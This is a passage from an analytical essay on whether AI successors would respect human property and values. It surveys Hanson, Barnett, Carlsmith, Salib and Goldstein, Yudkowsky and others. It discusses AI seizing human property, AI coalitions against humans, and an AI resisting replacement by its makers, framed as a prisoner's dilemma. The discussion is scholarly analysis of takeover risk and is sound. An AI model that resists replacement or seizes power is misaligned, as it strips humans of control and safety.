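Katja Grace, who broadly agrees with Hanson that law will matter more than values, points out that shared values would in principle be much better than trade. You gain a lot by trading with the world economy, but you would gain far more if everyone in it wanted above all to please you. That would require successors who want your life to go well, not just successors who want for themselves the same things you want for yourself.

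Grace prefers law mainly because it is easier to check whether someone obeys a simple rule than what they value. For example, a company that aims only to make cheap red paint may pollute a river. It is hard enough to check whether the company gives its workers proper toilet breaks, and nearly impossible to check whether all its decisions reflect human values, so we give it rules. Most people will be in the same position with AI systems, since they won't have built them and will have to take the builders' word for what values the systems have. Grace adds the condition that no single agent becomes more powerful than the rest of society for a long time, because that agent's values would then be what mattered.

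The AI researcher Matthew Barnett goes further than Grace. In an exchange with Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, he argues that adding powerful agents with different values doesn't necessarily make existing people worse off. He compares it to ordinary population growth, in which most new people don't share our values and each one reduces our share of power. Yet few of us would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, because more people means more trade and invention. Barnett doubts that it would be any worse to share the world with 80 billion agents of human ability, nine in ten of them AI systems. He makes an exception for AI systems that are warlike, cut off from our culture or naturally united against us.

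Byrnes replied that most people, including new ones, care about others for their own sake, at least a little. Perhaps one in a hundred is a sociopath who cooperates only out of self-interest, and even that many do serious damage. He dreads the thought of a world where nine in ten were like that. Barnett answered with Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the baker's self-interest. A completely selfish baker would still sell bread and obey the law, because cheats tend to get caught and nobody wants to deal with them afterwards.

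Barnett is right that selfish people can keep rules, but his baker stays honest because he needs customers and might go to prison. If he no longer needed anyone's money, only the threat of punishment would restrain him. To punish him, someone has to investigate, testify and perhaps fight, while everyone else benefits without helping. Indignation motivates much of the punishing that humans do, as when people report a theft from a stranger though they gain nothing by it. Purely selfish agents would be tempted to leave the punishing to others. Byrnes's point therefore applies to the penalty that Assadi relies on, because somebody has to care enough about a wrong done to humans to punish it, or expect to profit from doing so.

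Barnett has also argued, in a comment on one of Carlsmith's essays, that AI systems need not form a single coalition. Clever people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a group. Assadi similarly asks why a future conflict would be between AI systems and humans rather than between mixed groups of both. Carlsmith had doubted that laws protecting humans would still bind AI systems once those systems held most of the hard power.

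Barnett's comparison makes a united revolt look less likely. But clever people also live and work among everyone else, and would have to fight their own relatives. Humans could also lose their property without any coalition against them, if one AI seized it and the others didn't object. A reply to Barnett's comment makes a similar point, that unless many AI systems are reliably on our side, conflict among them may leave humans no better off. If AI systems are as divided as Barnett expects, they may find it just as hard to unite in our defence as against us.

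Filan raised the related worry that one seizure could set off others. If each of 100 AI systems had an independent 0.5% chance of attempting one, the chance that at least one would try would be about 39%, and the others would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought AIs might police each other to protect the system as a whole.

### Giving AI systems rights of their own

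AI systems that own nothing have little reason to protect property. Salib and Goldstein, a legal scholar and a philosopher, argue that current law makes conflict more likely. An AI system belongs to the company that made it. If its goals turn out to be partly wrong, the company will want to replace it, and the system will have reason to avoid being replaced. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to disable the other, although both would be better off at peace.

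In a simple game with invented payoffs, humans and an AI each get 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the victim 0. Each side therefore gains 1 by attacking, whatever the other does. Threatening the AI with punishment changes little, because it already expects to be switched off. A sweeping peace treaty wouldn't help either, because the victim of a breach might not survive to enforce it.

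Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Humans might give an AI computing time in exchange for a cancer treatment, and billions of small deals like this would make peace more valuable to both sides. If trade raised the value of mutual peace from 3 to 5, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. But each would still do better to attack if it expected an attack, so they would also need some trust. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that these rights are "not a panacea".

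Their proposal works through the trade term of the inequality, so it stops working if humans run out of things to sell. Assadi's version works through the penalty term and still applies when humans live entirely on their investments. He adds that refusing AI systems any rights is the surest way to unite them against us, and notes that slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate killing. He also thinks rights would push companies to build AI systems with better values, because a company could recover its costs only from a system that chose to hand over some of its wages. Filan replied that a company able to make a system want to do this could presumably give it other wishes too, which would make property rights much less necessary. Assadi answered that the first systems may be easy to align, but the values of later ones will drift, and people will need property law by then.

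Assadi puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10% if people follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that one system rapidly outgrows all the others, since nobody could then penalize it. He also expects AI systems to end up owning most of the world's property in any case. Rights would let them acquire it lawfully, but that would also give them more power over whatever humans had left.

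The timing of these rights matters. Assadi thinks today's models shouldn't have them, because the models lack goals that persist from one situation to another. If people wait too long, they may face systems that no longer need anything humans can grant. A company with a valuable AI would also have a strong reason to keep saying it was too early to grant it rights.

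## Would a future shaped by AI values be worse than one shaped by changed human values?

Even if the law holds and every human alive today has a long and comfortable life among AI successors, the successors would still decide what happens to everything else, which could eventually include a great many stars. In Lantz's paraphrase, Grace told Hanson that it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produced nothing she thought good. But without AI successors, human descendants would inherit the future, and they won't have our values either. Her worry is a reason to prefer human descendants only if AI successors would do worse.

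### Strange descendants of either kind

Hanson argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023) that the future was never going to share our values, even without AI. He claims that culture makes humans very pliable and that values change faster when economies grow faster, so our descendants will soon have very different values. The survey evidence gives some reason to doubt that values change as fast as economies grow, but slower change would only delay the result. If we care about the next million years, it hardly matters whether human values become unrecognisable in 200 years or 10,000.

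Hanson sees three main differences between this future and one in which a single AI suddenly takes over. People would make the AI from metal and mathematics instead of through sex and parenting, it would change much faster, and it would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. If we assume that living humans are safe, the last difference no longer applies, and speed matters less for the reason just given. The remaining difference is how people make their descendants, and Hanson doubts that it can matter so much. Most people who responded to him said that future humans must share far more of our values, but he found that they couldn't explain why.

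In a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he also complained that people compare the strangest AI of the far future with the humans of today. Early AI systems will probably be a lot like us, and humans of the far future may not be. This seems right, so we should compare the two kinds of descendant at the same date.

Mowshowitz thinks an average ancient Greek would accept most of our values on reflection, and he gave changed views on slavery as an example of a change that people of the past would come to endorse. He agreed with Hanson that the world of a billion years from now would repel most people at first. Hanson suggested that they might approve of most strange futures given enough time to adapt. Aaronson likewise guessed that Plato would find the modern world disorienting but think it ordinary after ten years.

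Hanson and Aaronson describe getting used to something, which is different from approving of it on reflection. People also get used to dictatorships. Ten years among us might change Plato's values without giving him a good reason to change them, so his eventual comfort wouldn't show that our values are better than his. Mowshowitz makes a stronger claim, which is the one that matters here.

### What would the ancient Greeks say?

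Carlsmith builds on Mowshowitz's claim to argue that we can't judge our descendants' values by how pleased those descendants are with them. We are glad that the Greeks didn't manage to fill the future with people who shared their values, but that doesn't mean we shouldn't worry about our own descendants' values. Almost any creature is glad that the process that created it didn't create something with different values instead. If we accidentally produced beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad that we hadn't been more careful.

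Carlsmith proposes asking whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that our values are not more Greek. One traditional answer is that they would. Aristotle defended slavery, but he would change his mind if someone could explain to him why nobody is by nature another person's property. If he had prevented later people from abolishing slavery, he would have made a mistake by his own standards.

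Nobody can run this test, but history offers a little evidence. Around the year 379, about seven centuries after Aristotle, the Greek-speaking bishop Gregory of Nyssa condemned slavery itself, arguing that God had made human beings in his image. So a man educated in the ancient world could reach the modern conclusion by argument, though from a premise that Aristotle didn't hold. Slavery then lasted for well over a thousand years, which fits Hanson's view that arguments rarely change a society's values. But a change can have causes other than argument and still be one that earlier people would accept if they thought it through. We also don't know whose verdict to ask for, since the people whom the Greeks enslaved would presumably have accepted Gregory's conclusion more readily than Aristotle would.

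Hanson seems to claim both that the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection, and that we should be relaxed about our descendants, just as we are glad the Greeks were relaxed about theirs. Carlsmith points out that these claims are hard to reconcile. If the Greeks would be horrified on reflection, we should expect to be horrified on reflection by our own descendants, and it is hard to see why we should welcome that. He suspects that Hanson overestimates the horror, but thinks the argument exposes something uncomfortable about the human future.

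If the ancient Greeks would mostly approve of us, human values have changed fairly benignly so far, and AI successors have a decent standard to meet. If they would not, the drift in human values is alarming, and that doesn't make drift in AI values any safer. Hanson would then be right that we have little reason to prefer human descendants, but only because both futures would be bad.

Hanson also described a possibility in between, in which Plato would come to share our views because he is human, but a very different mind would not. Values might converge from many starting points in one region of possible minds and change at random in another. He thinks AI systems will start on the same path as us. Their training on human writing somewhat supports this view, but retraining can change their behavior so easily that they might not stay on that path for long.

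### Can one missing value ruin the future?

Yudkowsky thinks an AI future would probably be far worse than a human one. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claims a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless its goals inherit human morality reliably and in detail. He would still be happy with a galaxy of strange beings who pursued pleasures he couldn't begin to imagine. But he thinks human values have several parts that the others depend on, so losing even one of them would ruin the whole.

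Yudkowsky gives three examples. A mind with nearly all our values but no sense of boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. A mind that wanted our favourite feelings, but didn't care what they were about, might feel that it was making discoveries and helping friends without doing either. A mind that put no value on experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he is not sure this is possible.

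Yudkowsky argues that a successful mind doesn't need boredom. He says it needs only enough curiosity to find a good option, which it can then stick with forever, whereas humans want some novelty for its own sake. That is plausible for a mind that has solved all its problems, but a mind with rivals or very hard problems would have reason to keep exploring for a long time.

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith cites Grace's observation that examples such as removing consciousness from the universe are rather special cases of values that differ slightly from ours, since that is not a small change. The more general argument for fragility comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Two sets of values may agree about familiar situations but disagree about the much larger range of possibilities open to a very powerful agent. The outcome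 that agent liked best might then be no better, by our standards, than a random arrangement of matter.

Suppose that a successor chooses among a million possible futures, that its ratings and ours both follow bell curves, and that the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.9. Its favourite will typically be about 4.9 standard deviations above average on its own scale, and we should expect it to be about 4.4 (0.9 × 4.9) above average on ours. Our own favourite would score about 4.9, so we would lose only about a tenth of the possible improvement. If the correlation fell to zero among the most extreme futures, we should expect the successor's favourite to be only average for us. Slightly wrong values are therefore disastrous only if the relation between the two sets of values changes at the extremes, and Carlsmith says that defenders of fragility need to explain much better when and why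 it would.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) describes another way for value to be fragile. The value of a future may be the *product* of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose each of N factors is independently and equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1. The average score is then 0.5, but the expected value of the future is only 2⁻ᴺ, or about 0.03 with five factors. In that case, a future better than 75% of the others scores just 0.034, and one better than 99.9% scores about 0.48. One serious flaw also does more damage than many small ones. Four scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 have an average of 0.74 and a product of about 0.07, whereas five scores of 0.74 have a product of about 0.22.

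The future could fall far short of its potential even if AI doesn't go wrong. Forethought imagines a future in which a hundred billion people are very happy and free, war is over, and Earth is a natural paradise. Those people might still treat digital minds as property, wrongly believe that pleasure is all that makes a life go well, or never spread beyond the solar system. On some moral views, any one of these would lose most of the value the future could have had.

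Whether such a future loses *most* of its value depends partly on how one measures value. Forethought counts the best future as more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and early extinction is better than getting the other future for certain. By this measure, anyone who would refuse to gamble that happy civilisation on a coin toss thinks it has at least half the value of the best future. Most people would probably refuse. Forethought concedes that its conclusion isn't intuitively obvious, but argues that most carefully worked-out moral theories lead to it.

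Someone who aims at a narrow target may still hit it. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aim to build them. They doubt that most people will come to agree on what is good and be moved to pursue it. But a minority who did care might bargain for a large share of the future, provided others didn't use threats to extort concessions. The number of successors who care about getting things right may therefore matter more than how closely their present values resemble ours.

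### Would other humans do any better?

If small differences in values lead to worthless futures, the differences between people could too. Carlsmith has friends who think that a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, or of people in machines that give them perfect illusions, would be excellent. Yudkowsky thinks both would be nearly worthless. If Yudkowsky and these friends all kept their views on reflection, the friends would be, by his values, much like an AI that wanted to turn the universe into paperclips.

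Carlsmith compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco area, an image from the writer Scott Alexander. Several lines share the same stations for a while, so it doesn't matter at first which train you take, but they later separate and end up on opposite sides of the map. Followers of different moral theories similarly agree that you should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but they would do very different things with unlimited power. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might fill the universe with bliss. A negative utilitarian, who wants only to reduce suffering, might prefer it empty. These two people could have the same sort of brain and upbringing, and write for the same blogs.

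Thinking harder might not lead different minds to the same values. Yudkowsky says that failed predictions correct a mind's false beliefs but not its goals. Soares expects the first powerful AI systems to have many conflicting drives, and thinks their final goals will depend on exactly how they resolve those conflicts. Carlsmith thinks this sounds a lot like people. Many people also mostly want good things for themselves and their families. Two complete egoists could have identical characters and still disagree about who should have everything, because each would want it for himself.

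Taken far enough, this reasoning would lead each of us to distrust everyone else with the future, and even to distrust ourselves after reading a good book or falling in love, since our values might have shifted slightly. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. He wants to show that Yudkowsky's assumptions lead towards the conclusion unless something else rules it out.

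The argument brings humans and AI systems closer together by making humans look worse, whereas Hanson also tries to make AI systems look better. It needs several assumptions:

1. Somebody eventually gains enough power to remake the world almost exactly as they want.
2. Values that agree in ordinary life come apart under that much power, even when they differ only a little.
3. Reflection doesn't bring different people's values back together.
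4. People's selfish wants keep growing, so they never have enough and turn to helping others.

All four are open to question. The first seems especially doubtful for humans, because laws, rivals and short lives have so far kept any human from gaining such power. Carlsmith concludes that much of the problem is about the balance of power rather than anyone's values. But he warns that dividing power among many AI systems helps only if some of them, or some humans with real power, care about something good. For example, a galaxy shared peacefully by AI systems that value staples and others that value drawing pins would be only slightly better than one full of paperclips.

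The argument also implies that people who fear AI more than human descendants must believe value is fragile enough for AI values to ruin the future, but sturdy enough to survive the differences among humans. To illustrate, suppose a future keeps a share e^(−kd) of its possible value, where d is how far its makers' values are from ours and k is how fragile value is. Let d be 1 for human descendants and 5 for AI successors, both invented numbers.

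| Fragility (k) | Value kept by human descendants | Value kept by AI successors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |
| 0.3 | 74% | 22% | 52 points |
| 3 | 5% | almost none | 5 points |

The difference between the two futures is large only if value is neither very sturdy nor very fragile. If it is very sturdy, both futures are good, and if it is very fragile, both lose nearly everything. Even in the last row, 5% of a galaxy is far more than nothing, so someone who cared about the total amount of good might still strongly prefer human descendants. The middle row is plausible, since it roughly matches the view of Mowshowitz, who says he could live happily with ancient Chinese values but not with paperclips.

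### Successors with no experience

Yudkowsky and Soares also have an argument that doesn't depend on the future resembling us. Some people see no great loss if AI replaces humanity. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the reward-based training that AI developers use, has called it arrogant to think that our form should last forever. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for a future with many strange kinds of mind, but they argue on their book's website that a superintelligence built in a hurry would probably not create one. It might have no experiences of its own, and even if it did, it would be unlikely to want a universe full of other flourishing minds. It would use up the resources that any other civilisation needed.

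Someone who welcomes strange minds still has a reason not to give all the power to just any strange mind. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that enjoying variety in other creatures is itself a human value. People who say they don't mind what the future is like usually picture exotic civilisations and overlook the possibility of a universe with nobody in it.

Hanson told Mowshowitz that he would be disappointed by vast uniformity, but that a future with many complex parts interacting would look interesting to him. Soares has written a parable about this, in which an AI kills everyone and fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows. The shows are complex in a technical sense, because the puppets never say quite the same thing twice, but nobody is watching and the AI has no feelings. Even if the AI spared everyone now alive, the parable would still show that complexity isn't enough, because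 most people would want somebody to be there to experience it.

Every human generation has been able to feel. Even the cruellest societies in history contained people who enjoyed their food, mourned their dead and loved at least a few others. They could assume that their descendants would have feelings too, because those descendants would inherit the same kind of brain. There is no known way to tell whether an AI system feels anything.

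Hanson doubts that this is much of a problem. When Grace told him that an enjoyable experience matters more than a process that merely makes a number go up, he said that we could get experience very cheaply, by adding it to every AI. Customers would want systems that at least seemed to have experiences, and the easiest way to achieve that might be to give them real ones. He guessed that people would pay at least 5% more for an assistant or cook with experiences. Grace thought they might prefer one without. She also wasn't sure that anyone could add conscious joy cheaply.

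The market argument looks weak, because customers can pay only for what they can detect, and a system that has learned from a vast amount of human writing can already describe joy convincingly whether or not it feels any. Hanson also said that either things with complex behaviour are conscious or they aren't, and that nobody will ever see physical proof. If complex behaviour is enough for consciousness, capable AI systems will have experiences, and this part of the argument for human descendants fails. Otherwise, people could fill the universe with systems that feel nothing and never find out.

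The uncertainty matters even for someone who thinks AI successors are probably conscious. Suppose there is a 30% chance that they have no experiences, and that a future without experience is worth nothing. An AI future with conscious successors would then have to be about 43% better than a human future for the two options to have the same expected value. That is possible, since the successors might be happier than people or live longer. But the same discount would apply to emulations of human brains if we were equally unsure whether they were conscious, even though they would start with human values. It would not apply to biological descendants, even if their values were very different from ours.

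Humans and AI systems differ less sharply in their regard for other minds. Humans have always cared about somebody, but often not about foreigners, slaves or animals. Forethought notes that tens of billions of farmed animals a year live miserable lives. If human descendants treated digital minds the same way, a human future could contain enormous suffering. An AI successor might do better. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that developers, unlike evolution, can aim for virtue, and so could produce AI systems more virtuous than any person. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that people left in charge would achieve less than 1% of what the best future could offer, mainly because they rarely try to find out what would be best.

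That argument applies only to AI systems that have passed demanding tests of their motives and philosophical ability, and nobody yet has such tests. It is still a good reason not to assume that humans would always be better.

### Is human drift itself a disaster?

Hanson has become much more pessimistic about how human values are changing. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay on the blog Nothing Human, quotes and explains his view. He thinks humans have done well because groups tried different customs and the ones that worked spread. This process needs plenty of variety, enough pressure to weed out bad customs, and change that isn't too fast. Hanson thinks it still works for business methods, which are easy to vary, but has broken down for deeper norms, such as those about marriage and children. In his account, a few hundred national cultures absorbed hundreds of thousands of peasant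 cultures, and a single elite culture now dominates the world. Peace and wealth keep failing cultures alive, and activists push for changes that have little to do with helping a culture survive.

Hanson takes falling birth rates as the clearest symptom. He expects the world's population to shrink and innovation to stop within about 50 to 100 years. Over the following centuries, he expects the descendants of insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to repopulate the world and build a new civilisation. Nothing Human finds the innovation forecast the weakest part of this. The UN projects that the world's population will not peak until around 2080, and the economist whose model Hanson relies on says his results are not a forecast. Hanson accepts that cheap enough human-level AI could keep innovation going, which looks much more likely now that AI is speeding up research at leading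 companies.

In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson is a bit more optimistic, if AI of roughly human level arrives before civilisation declines. Most people don't want markets to control much more of human life, but they seem more willing to let markets run the world of AI. Hanson thinks competition there could be strong enough to end cultural drift, because culture seems to him to evolve healthily in technology and commerce, which markets already drive. He thinks this could fail if people loved AI systems so much that they protected them from competition, or feared them so much that they forced them to keep to human culture. In another discussion on his blog, Overcoming Bias, a participant who appears to be Hanson expected AI systems to suffer from cultural drift too, unless they did something big to solve it.

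If Hanson is right, the human alternative is worse than most people assume, which makes an AI future look better by comparison. But he now judges values by whether they help a culture last and spread. In an interview with Daniel Faggella, he says a worthy successor must be adaptive. The Greek test judges values by whether earlier people would accept them on reflection, and a culture can easily pass one test and fail the other. For example, a sect that forbade its daughters to read might have many children and last for centuries, even if earlier people would reject its values on reflection.

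Readers of Hanson's post made similar objections. One pointed out that "maladaptive" doesn't mean bad, because what is good depends on what people want, not on what their genes would favour. Another compared selection to a river that cuts a canyon without aiming at the shape it produces. The same reader added that AI systems would reshape the markets that were supposed to select them. A third asked why we should want AI cultures to be more adaptive, when the obvious adaptation would be to leave humans out.

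Hanson could answer that a culture has to survive before it can be good. That is true, but we would still need a reason to prefer one culture that could survive over another. While humans are the main customers, competition will favour AI systems that people like, which may share some of our values. If AI systems come to trade mostly with each other, competition will favour whatever makes them useful to other AI systems. Some human values, such as keeping promises, would probably still be useful. There is less reason to expect competition to favour enjoying life, unless experience turns out to be necessary for doing the work well.
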